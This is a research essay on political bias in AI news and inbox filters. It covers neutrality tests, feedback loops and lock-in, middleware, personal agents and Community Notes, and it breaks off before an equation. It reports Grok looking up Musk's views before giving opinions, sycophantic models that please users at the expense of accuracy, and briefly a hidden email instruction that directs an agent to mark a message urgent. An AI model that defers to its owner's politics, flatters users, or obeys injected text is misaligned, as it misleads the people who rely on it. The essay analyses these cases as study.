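Forcing a choice probably exaggerates the split, but chatbots' answers about the news show a similar one. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, almost a quarter of chatbot responses failed a neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios depend on what Forum AI counts as neutral, though only a very different standard would reverse a ratio of 16 to 1.

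### When a model looks up its owner's opinion

An owner's interests can also influence a filter without any instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

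It didn't happen every time. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments from both sides. The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources that represent all parties. Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that Musk owned its maker and so looked to his views for an opinion to give, which he thought was probably unintended. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation: Grok had searched for the company's or Musk's views "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

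In an earlier episode, in February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* traces this to a change in the system prompt's instructions, which xAI blamed on an employee who had come from OpenAI. Unlike the July problem, this one could have been found by anyone who read the system prompt.

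Both episodes involve an owner's opinions and reputation, and neither shows that money changed a verdict. But if a model can pick up its owner's politics unprompted, it could also judge its owner's products or advertisers leniently, and testers would have to check for that specifically. Commercial interest probably has more influence through the ranking weights described earlier. If one camp's posts provoke more replies, that camp gains reach even if nobody at the company wants it to.

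### Could any filter be neutral?

With so many ways for bias to get in, removing all of it looks hopeless in practice. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that it is impossible in principle too. They write about AI systems in general, but the argument applies to filters roughly as follows:

1. A filter has to treat some items differently from others, or it does nothing.
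2. To do that, it needs a standard for what misleads or what matters, and every standard puts some values ahead of others. Even one that asks only for civility goes against people who think the situation calls for anger.
3. Splitting the difference doesn't help, because the midpoint between two camps is a political position as well.
4. Leaving everything alone doesn't help either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. If an organised campaign floods the library mailing list, a filter that marks nothing helps the campaign.
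5. Whatever a filter does, then, it favours some views over others.

Fisher and colleagues add that even if a system were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

The argument about inaction works best against neutrality of effect. In *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Fisher and colleagues recall that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished this from neutrality of procedure and of aim, and thought that neutrality of effect was impossible. An operator could accept the argument and still be neutral in procedure and aim, by applying the same rules to everyone and not trying to help either camp. Fisher and colleagues also agree with another philosopher, Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees, so some filters can be far less biased than others even if perfect neutrality is impossible. A detector with false-flag rates of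 9% and 11% for the two camps isn't neutral, but it is much closer than one with 6% and 14%.

The claim about standards is also weaker for some items than for others. The council's agenda lists either a closure or a consultation, and both camps can read it. Good evidence helps AI systems a great deal with questions like this. In the Stanford study, the best setup scored 0.90 on macro F1 (an average across types of verdict) with evidence curated by the researchers, and 0.27 without it. But somebody has to curate the evidence and decide which claims to check. A filter that checked only camp B's claims could be right every time and still give readers a false idea of which camp makes more mistakes.

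I think people can agree on how to test a filter without sharing values. That agreement settles what to measure, though it doesn't settle every dispute.

People who disagree about the library can still accept that an honest post should have the same chance of being wrongly flagged whoever wrote it. Researchers can check this, for instance with flip tests, which change only the name of the party or person in a post. The camps would still have to agree on which errors to equalise, because a filter that wrongly flags each camp's honest posts at the same rate may still miss more of one camp's manipulation.

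### When one camp gets more flags

If one camp manipulates more than another, a fair filter will flag it more, even with equal false-flag rates for both. Forcing the numbers of flags to match would mean leaving manipulation unflagged on one side or flagging honest posts on the other. Fisher and colleagues similarly point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system required to balance them may have to include worse material.

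*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used a set of fact-checked statements by US politicians and others with a party affiliation. Among the statements labelled simply true or false, 62% of those from Republicans were labelled false (1,299 of 2,107), compared with 44% of those from Democrats (633 of 1,440). A filter that flagged false statements without error would flag a larger share of the Republicans' statements in this set. But fact-checkers choose which statements to check, so these percentages don't show how often each party's members say false things in general.

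The trouble is that a biased filter can produce the same pattern. Suppose each camp in the library dispute writes 500 posts, and the filter catches 90% of manipulative posts from either side. Here are two possibilities, with numbers rounded:

| | Manipulative posts, A and B | False-flag rates, A and B | Wrong flags, A and B | All flags, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conduct, uneven filter | 25 and 25 | 6% and 14% | 29 and 67 | 51 and 89 |
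| Unequal conduct, even filter | 1 and 49 | 10% and 10% | 50 and 45 | 51 and 89 |

The operator can't tell the two cases apart by counting flags, because camp A gets 51 and camp B gets 89 in both. If the camps behave equally well, the filter is treating honest members of camp B unfairly. If camp B wrote 49 of the 50 manipulative posts, the filter is treating honest posts from both camps alike, although nearly every flag on camp A is wrong.

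When camp B complains, the operator can't use the filter's flags alone to show that B's posts contain more manipulation. Camp B disputes that those flags are correct, and the same defense would excuse any filter, however lopsided. Someone has to judge a sample of posts from each camp, including posts the filter didn't flag, without seeing which ones it flagged.

The standard also has to be independent of the filter in practice. A second LLM may share the first one's misconceptions. Human fact-checks may not be independent either, because a filter may have learned from them or may consult them. For example, PolitiFact was the source that chatbots cited most often in the Stanford study, so agreement with its verdicts would be weak evidence that the chatbots are fair. NewsGuard's ratings were at least separate from the verdicts that Loru and colleagues tested. But if NewsGuard is too generous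 to some right-leaning outlets, some of the verdicts they counted as errors were correct.

Sometimes there is no independent standard, such as a document, for deciding whether a message like "Every parent who cares has already signed" is unfair pressure or ordinary campaigning. An operator could ask people from both sides of the dispute, but if their answers split along the same lines, there is no agreed way to count the filter's errors, so the operator can't equalise error rates between the sides.

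## How could a filter's bias entrench itself?

A biased filter does limited harm if its users notice the bias and can correct it or leave. A bias becomes entrenched when people's use of the filter makes the bias harder to notice or correct. This might happen through the habits and records the filter leaves behind, the trust it has built up, what it learns from its users, or a decline in their ability to judge for themselves. The evidence ranges from a large field experiment to untested arguments. Most of it concerns social media feeds and chatbots, so applying it to personal filters requires some inference.

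### Traces that remain when the algorithm is off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had used the chronological one, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

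Turning the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval: 0.04 to 0.21). If the index is roughly bell-shaped, a random person who switched to the algorithm would score as more conservative than a random person who didn't about 53.5% of the time. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, even though about three times as many people took part in that test.

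Turning the algorithm off did not undo the effect of turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithmic feed showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who were new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so their newest-first feed still drew on a list that the algorithm had shaped.

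This explanation is less certain than the main result. In the switch-on test, the data on followed accounts come from only 556 people. The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same users. They compared two groups who had initially chosen different feeds and may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The shift in views occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and neither test changed which party people supported.

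The 2020 experiments on Meta's platforms seem to point the other way. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that three months of chronological feeds changed what people saw but not their political knowledge or key attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that political attitudes also didn't change when reshared content or posts from like-minded sources were cut. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the cut to like-minded sources in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Removing political advertising for six weeks had no detectable effect either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

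All four experiments took something away from people who were used to having it. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they did that on X, so the results are compatible. But the Meta results don't support the idea of lasting traces either, because removing an algorithm would change nothing whether its influence had persisted or it had never had any. The Meta feeds were also unusual at the time. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that Meta's emergency measures after the election reduced misinformation in the control group's algorithmic feed, making it look better than it normally would. A cleaner test would be to turn the algorithm on for half of a group of people who use chronological feeds, turn it off again after seven weeks, and survey everyone seven weeks later.

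A personal filter could leave similar traces. Gmail's AI Inbox, for example, treats frequent contact as a sign that a sender matters. If a fault in such a filter pushes the library group's messages to the bottom, the parent opens and answers fewer of them, which makes the group look less important to her. Even if the operator fixed the fault a year later, that year's records would still make her seem less interested in the group than she was.

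### Why a better filter might not win

Trust can keep a whole product in place in much the same way. Forethought thinks that trust lock-in, where people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it, could begin with a tool built to manipulate people and marketed as a neutral aid. A mediocre early tool is perhaps the likelier cause, and its maker would have a commercial reason to let it praise itself and disparage its rivals. This is especially easy for a filter because it also ranks the news about its competitors. For example, a review showing that a rival makes half as many errors could end up fortieth in the inbox of everyone who might act on it.

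Even users who saw the review would struggle to confirm it. Suppose the established filter misjudges 2% of items and the rival 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a user would have to check about 2,300 items from each filter, which would take more than seven months at ten items a day from each.

Forethought considers trust lock-in the central concern for tools that track misinformation, because a tool that people trust to settle what's true has enormous influence. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI automates development, the main constraint will increasingly be computing power, which less responsible organisations can also get.

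Forethought argues for this but offers no measurements. The nearest evidence is about habit and comes from *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). It draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems, later chose one to use, and were paid for accuracy. Seventy-one percent returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The paper's figures imply a rate of about 65% when the models had neutral labels and 77% when they had their brand names. Brand names seem to add some loyalty, but most of the habit was present without them. Returning to a model that gave good answers is also sensible. Lock-in would require people to stay even after a clearly better model appeared, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

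### Tools that get better at the wrong thing

A filter could also improve steadily and still mislead its users. Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways that people fail to detect. The underlying problem is a lack of ground truth, meaning answers that developers can check independently. Developers can check forecasts against what happened, but they often have nothing to check judgements about unfair pressure against, so they might train the filter on a substitute, such as whether users found a flag helpful. As the filter gets better at producing flags that users find helpful, its flags probably become more accurate at first, but with enough optimisation the difference between "helpful" and "correct" starts to matter.

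Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear, shows how this could happen. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. A GPT model with its default behaviour made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, much as a model set up to supply confirming examples did. Random sequences that fitted the rule worked better because some of them contradicted what people expected. The harm came from the model's choice of examples, which a fact-checker would not have caught because the examples also fitted the true rule.

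A filter could do the same to someone who already suspects that camp B is dishonest. If it kept showing her accurately flagged posts from camp B, she would become more confident in her suspicion without learning how often camp A also posts manipulative content.

Knowing about the tilt only partly helps users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a theoretical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how its advice makes the user feel. In the model, sophisticated users can correct for the predictable part of the slant, but they still learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. Suppose a news digest always overstates the lead of the reader's party by 3 points. A reader who knows this can subtract 3. But if the digest reports a 4-point lead whether the true lead is 1 point or 7, the reader can't work out the true lead from the report.

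There is fairly good evidence that an AI can please people at the expense of what they learn. It's less clear that this fault would go unnoticed. The researchers could detect it in the number task because the task has a right answer, but Forethought is most concerned about questions that have no right answer or whose answers are very hard to check. This makes the worry hard to confirm or dismiss.

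### Asking to be shielded

Users may also ask for a biased filter. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, expects people to have AI assistants choose much of what they see, which could be crucial for resisting manipulation. But some may ask their assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views that they find reprehensible but that may be correct. If the assistant does this well, they will never see the argument that would have made them withdraw the request. Finnveden adds that communities might pressure their members to filter this way, even if that isn't the stated aim.

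Suppose the parent is tired of being insulted and tells her filter to hide any post in favour of shorter library hours. The council later publishes figures showing that hardly anyone visits after six and that the savings would pay for Saturday opening, which she wants. Her neighbours in camp B share the figures with comments supporting shorter hours, so the filter hides every copy. The filter has done what she asked, and because she doesn't see the figures, she has no reason to reconsider the rule. If she had told it to hide insults instead, she would have avoided most of the unpleasantness and still seen the figures. The risk comes mainly from rules that select posts by their conclusions.

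The evidence so far is suggestive and concerns what users want. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one, when people were paid for accurate answers. But preferring sources that share one's views is much weaker than asking never to hear the other side, which many people with that preference would probably refuse to do.

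At the extreme, society could split into communities that each rely on their own assistant, which gives members reasons to distrust the other communities' assistants. This is speculation, but researchers have begun to test one part of it, whether models with different audiences diverge.

### Filters that learn from the people they influence

Törnberg and colleagues made pairs of identical copies of three open-weight models. They trained one copy in each pair on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 12% of the questions for one model, 21% for another and 41% for the third. In every training run, the differences were, on average, in the expected political direction.

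The researchers chose a lopsided audience and strong training to make any effect visible. With gentler training, the copies of the two models they tested differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. In a smaller experiment, pooling the feedback reduced divergence from 31.9%, when each copy learned from its own audience, to 3.8%, when both learned from everyone. The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models that learned from their users. Small initial differences could grow into lasting ones, but only if users cared enough about political fit and the models adapted strongly enough. Nobody has shown that real users would notice differences of this size and switch models in response.

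Pooling everyone's feedback avoids that split but may create another problem. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that a single model can lock a whole population into a false belief:

1. People form opinions, partly from honest evidence, and the model learns those opinions.
2. The model combines the opinions and repeats the result to everyone.
3. Each person takes the answer as independent confirmation, although it already includes her own opinion, and becomes more confident.
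4. The model learns from these more confident people, and the cycle repeats.

In the paper's mathematical version, *N* − 1 people consult one model. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain never to settle on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to settle on the truth eventually. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so a slight increase in either weight is enough for lock-in.

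Surprisingly, views can become entrenched in this model even though people never stop receiving new, genuine evidence. This is because the confidence they gain from evidence grows by the same amount each round, while the confidence they gain from hearing their own views repeated back multiplies. The result depends on people never realising that those views are their own. The threshold may also be harder to reach than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

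In one simulation, an LLM played 100 people and another copy of it played an authority that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This shows how LLMs behave when told to consult a trusted authority, but people may behave differently.

The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. If the loop narrows people's ideas, the variety of ideas in their messages should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, this happened at all three version changes the researchers could study. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users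 and controlled for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot might, for instance, change what people use it for. Conversation can also become much less varied without people adopting a false belief that nobody can correct.

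### A small model of the loop

A simpler, purely illustrative model shows what outside evidence can do. Suppose the truth about some question is 0. The user starts at 0, so she is right, and the filter starts at 10. In each round, she moves 30% of the way towards the filter, and the filter, which learns from her reactions, moves 10% of the way towards her. In a second version, the filter also moves 5% of the way towards the truth each round because it gives some weight to outside evidence, such as council records.

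| Round | User, no outside evidence | Filter, no outside evidence | User, 5% evidence | Filter, 5% evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Without outside evidence, both settle at 7.5, because the user moves three times as readily as the filter and so covers three-quarters of the distance between them. After ten rounds, their disagreement, which was the only sign that something was wrong, has almost disappeared. If the operator then asked her whether the filter's judgements were sound, she would say yes, and so would every other user with the same history.

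With 5% outside evidence, the error eventually halves about every 19 rounds. The user's error rises to about 6.1 before it starts to fall, and if each round is a week, it takes more than a year to drop below 1. The user can't easily compensate for a filter that ignores outside evidence. If the user gives it 5% weight and the filter gives it none, the error halves only about every 60 rounds, because the filter has three times as much influence over where the pair ends up.

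In this model, evidence eventually corrects the bias as long as it keeps getting some steady weight. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, the bias can persist even then, because confidence in the echoes grows until new evidence has almost no effect. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether people and filters keep giving real weight to evidence that contradicts them, and the experiments so far don't settle that.

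### Losing the skill to notice

Users can supply outside evidence only while they are able and willing to check things for themselves. Forethought expects that if users gradually lose this ability, the other risks will get worse.

The best recent evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. Some participants could use GPT-5 for the first part of a short session, then lost it without warning. In the larger fractions experiment, they solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the AI. In the reading experiment, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the other group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

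How people used the AI seems to matter. In the larger fractions experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A filter usually gives the answer, as a flag or a finished ranking, unless the user asks for more.

These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect persists for hours or days, or accumulates over months of use. In the month-long study of fake news described earlier, people's ability at the start of each session didn't change significantly, but signs of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Rani and colleagues read the rise as growing reliance. However, they had removed in advance the news items that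 their system got wrong, so it was reasonable for people to learn to agree with it more often. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and it can't show whether people would have kept agreeing if the chatbot had started to make mistakes.

Yang and colleagues argue that persuasion, reliance on AI for thinking and feedback loops probably amplify one another. In the small model, a user who checks things for herself slowly corrects a filter that never checks anything. If she stops checking, nothing corrects her or the filter. The three are therefore more worrying together than separately, but no experiment has yet tested the combination.

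### What might prevent entrenchment

We have good reasons to doubt that any of this will go far, starting with the small size of the measured effects. Seven weeks of X's algorithm moved views by 0.12 standard deviations, and the ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed warmth towards the other party by about two degrees. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters who discussed a policy issue with an LLM moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position. When the models conversed naturally, without steering, the researchers detected no persuasion and could rule out even the smallest effect they had planned to look for.

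How reassuring this is depends on the outside evidence. Suppose the user in the small model moves only 3% towards the filter each round and the filter only 1% towards her. Without outside evidence, they still end up at 7.5, just later. But if the filter also moves 5% towards the truth each round, her error peaks at about 2.6, compared with 6.1 earlier, because the evidence has more time to correct the filter before she moves far towards it.

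Most people have other sources. The parent might see a poster about the vote at the library, or hear about it from a neighbour who doesn't use the filter. Research on groups that mix people and AI also gives some hope. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. It cites another with preliminary signs that mixed networks end up less polarized, but also work showing that interaction with AI can amplify small biases in people's judgement. Other sources protect people less if they use the same model or fact-checks as the filter.

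Public embarrassment works well against crude bias but poorly against bias that shows up only in totals. When an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, OpenAI acknowledged the problem within days and quickly withdrew the update. Users caught Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions soon after Grok 4 came out. Anyone could see these faults in a single conversation, whereas no single result looks strange when a filter wrongly buries 14% of one camp's posts and 6% of the other's.

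Fear of trust lock-in may not justify delaying these tools until they are better. Forethought argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back. An early filter that outsiders can audit may be better than the one that would otherwise have gained that advantage.

Agreeing on methods early may also help. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that people are more willing to support a strong new method while they still expect it to confirm what they believe. Before a filter has judged any posts about the library, both camps might accept the same test of its fairness, since each expects to do well. Once the filter has flagged one camp's posts 89 times and the other's 51 times, the camp with more flags has a reason to reject the test, whether or not the flags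 are right.

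## Whose judgement should a filter follow?

People who agree on how to test a filter may still disagree about who should decide what it does with each post. In the library dispute, somebody has to judge whether "Every parent who cares has already signed" deserves a flag. That could be the filter's operator, experts such as professional fact-checkers, or the parent herself. The filter could also act only when people from both camps agree. The table compares these four options on five tests.

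| Whose judgement | Accuracy | Resistance to capture | Exposure to disagreement | Effort for the user | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | Varies with its models and motives | Weak, since one owner can change the rules | Whatever the operator picks | None | No new party sees the data |
| Experts' | High on claims they can check | Fair, but one camp may reject them | Depends on which claims they check | Very little | Good, since they mostly check public claims |
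| The user's own | Limited by her time and knowledge | Strong against owners, weak against her own wishes | As much as she allows | High | Poor if an outside tool reads private messages |
| Agreement between opposed groups | High for what they approve, but they approve little | Strong against one camp, weaker against organised voting | Both sides must approve, so bitter disputes get little coverage | None for readers, a lot for raters | Good for readers, but ratings reveal raters' politics |

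### Operators and experts

Most filters follow their operator's judgement because that is easiest. The user doesn't have to do anything, and no outsider has to read her messages. But she depends on the operator's motives, and those can change overnight with a new owner or, as with Grok, a new line in a system prompt.

Experts are harder for an owner to control, since they have their own methods and reputations. But professional fact-checking takes a lot of skilled labour and struggles to keep pace with what people post (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, *Beyond Community Notes*, 2026). Platforms that paid for it also faced complaints of bias, particularly from the political right. Whether or not those complaints were fair, an expert's verdict is unlikely to persuade readers who don't trust the expert. In January 2025, Meta announced that notes written by users would replace its US fact-checking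 programme.

Small, politically balanced groups of laypeople can sometimes judge contested political news as well as professional fact-checkers, according to research cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). But laypeople also rely on fact-checkers. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that crowd-written notes about claims already known to be misleading are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. A platform that drops its fact-checkers may therefore end up with worse notes too.

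### Middleware

The best-known plan for letting users decide is middleware, filtering software from a third party that sits between a platform and its users. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a remedy for the power that a few companies hold over political debate. The platform would still host posts and connect people, but it would open its data to competing filter providers. A user might choose one run by a newspaper, a church or a consumer group, which would label, rank or hide posts by its own rules. This would keep any single company's bias from reaching everyone without requiring a government to decide what a good feed looks like.

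Critics mostly doubt that this would work in practice. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platform regulation and is sympathetic to the idea, raised several problems in 2021. It wasn't clear who would pay. Each provider would have to repeat expensive work, such as reviewing posts in dozens of languages. And a provider can't rank private posts from a user's friend without reading them, which the friend never agreed to. LLMs have since made the repeated work much cheaper, but providers would still have to read the friend's posts without consent.

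Bluesky comes closest to a working version of middleware. Its open protocol lets outsiders offer custom feeds, which are lists of posts picked by their software, and run labelers, which are services that attach labels to posts. Each subscriber decides whether a given label should hide a post, cover it with a warning or do nothing. Labels work across the apps built on the protocol (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026, *Community Notes Across Platforms*), so a user who changes apps can keep her filter. Bluesky largely avoids Keller's privacy problem because its posts are public. The parent's inbox is private, so the same arrangement would suit it much less well.

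Building a feed used to require programming, but a user can now describe one to an LLM. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) suggests going further with "forkable" recommenders, which are open-source ranking algorithms that a user can copy, alter and compare side by side. It also suggests letting communities design feeds together, or vote each day on what the feed should favour, such as local news. These are proposals, and the daily vote in particular would show whether people want this much involvement.

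### Personal agents as filters

A personal AI agent, software that acts for one person across many services, would move the whole filter to the user's side. It could read the parent's mail, group chats and feeds and show her each morning what needs her attention. It could detect that the neighbourhood list and the school newsletter are about the same vote, which no single platform's filter can do. If it works through her own browser or phone, it may not need any platform's cooperation.

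The agent would follow her instructions, but a company trained the model that interprets them. If she asks it to hide "unfair" posts, the model's interpretation of "unfair" decides most cases, and the earlier comparison of GPT and Grok on election picks suggests how much models can differ on such judgements. So an agent protects her more from the platform's judgement than from the model maker's.

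It also gives manipulators a new target. A sender can hide text in an email telling any agent that reads it to mark the message urgent. A fooled agent can do more harm if it can reply or delete than if it can only sort, so a filtering agent should probably have permission to read and rank but not to act. The privacy problem is also worse than with middleware, because the agent reads everything her friends send her in confidence. Running the model on her own device would help, though models that fit on a phone are weaker than the best ones.

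### How many people use such controls, and who pays?

Good counts are scarce, but figures for simpler controls suggest that most people leave settings alone. In the experiment on X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues, only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, although it was one tap away. Ad blockers are a major exception. Perhaps three in ten internet users have one, but ad blockers need no configuring and their benefit is obvious. It is much harder to persuade people to use a filter whose setup involves writing a paragraph about their values.

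Cheng and colleagues list five ways to fund social media without advertising: public money, donations, subscriptions, ownership by members, and an open protocol on which companies sell services. A filter could be funded in the same ways. Subscriptions give the provider a reason to please users rather than advertisers, but they leave out people who won't pay. Public money makes the filter available to everyone, but it gives the government a way to put pressure on the provider.

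A filter can cost each user little if many people share it, whereas the user of a private filter must pay the whole cost. Arora and colleagues built a prototype labeler, Crossnote, which finds Bluesky posts that repeat a claim already corrected on X and attaches the existing note. They estimate $151 in model fees per million posts. They collected 12.8 million English-language posts in two weeks, excluding replies, so running it for a year at that volume would cost about $50,000, or $5 each for 10,000 subscribers. That excludes hosting, and more notes would raise the cost because more posts would need checking.

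### Zuckerman v. Meta

A platform can also forbid such tools. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wants to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would automatically unfollow all of a Facebook user's friends without unfriending them, leaving the newsfeed effectively empty. This would clear the list of followed accounts, the kind of trace that seemed to outlast X's algorithm. Users could also donate data to a study of how this control affects them. Zuckerman hasn't released the extension because Meta threatened to sue a British developer over a similar one, and he fears it would do the same to him.

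In May 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued Meta on behalf of Ethan Zuckerman. The suit relied on a lesser-known part of Section 230, the US law best known for shielding platforms from liability for what users post. That part, Section 230(c)(2)(B), protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology joined, argued that Congress meant this to cover tools like Zuckerman's extension. As a fallback, the suit asked the court to declare that the extension breaks neither Meta's terms of service nor US and Californian laws on computer misuse.

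The court dismissed the case on November 22, 2024, without prejudice, so Zuckerman may sue again. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists it as concluded. Nobody yet knows whether Section 230 protects user-run filters, and a developer without a law firm has good reason to avoid testing the question in court. Developers bear the legal risk, while the benefit goes to users who pay little or nothing, so I expect too few of these tools to be built even if most of them would turn out to be legal.

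### Would people wall themselves in?

The main objection to user control is that people will use it to avoid disagreement. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and most conservatives picked the fact-checking chatbot that shared their politics, which is some evidence for this. Some users may go further and ask for the kind of shielding described in the previous section. If each camp in the library dispute chose its own filter, the two might soon be unable to agree on what the council had proposed.

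Supporters of user control can reply that the operator's defaults are a bigger concern than users' own filters, because so few people change the defaults. Suppose 20% of the political posts in a feed come from the other camp, and 5% of users switch to a filter that removes all such posts. Average exposure falls from 20% to 19%. If the operator instead lowers the default to 15% and everybody keeps it, average exposure falls to 15%, though no user chose the change.

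The reply is right about averages, but the 5% could have a disproportionate influence. Andreou and Sirivianos report that a small minority of raters casts most of the ratings on Community Notes, and other political activity is probably similarly concentrated. If the most active members of each camp are cut off from the other side, a healthy average shouldn't reassure us much.

Easy switching should reduce the harm of a bad choice, since the user can undo it. But someone whose filter hides every post from camp B gets no sign that anything is missing, so she has little reason to switch. Comparing two feeds side by side, as Cheng and colleagues propose, would show her what her filter hides. A filter could also open a different feed for an hour each month, unless she declines. This would be a small nuisance, but it would probably do more to keep users from being cut off from opposing views than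 taking away their choice of filter, which would return the decision to the operator.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging takes the decision away from any one person or camp by looking for agreement between usual opponents. (Two of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a version of it for feeds.) X's Community Notes is the largest working example, and it goes through five steps:

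1. A volunteer or an AI writer proposes a note on a post. At first, only the volunteers, called contributors, can see it.
2. Contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. An algorithm compares these ratings with everything else the same people have rated and places each rater and each note on a scale of viewpoints. Nobody tells it who is left-wing or right-wing. It puts people who rate the same notes alike close together, and the resulting scale largely matches left and right.
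4. It estimates how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. If the result is high enough, X shows the note to everyone who sees the post.
5. It repeats the calculation as ratings come in, so a note can appear and later vanish.

The algorithm looks for the values that best fit this equation across millions of ratings:

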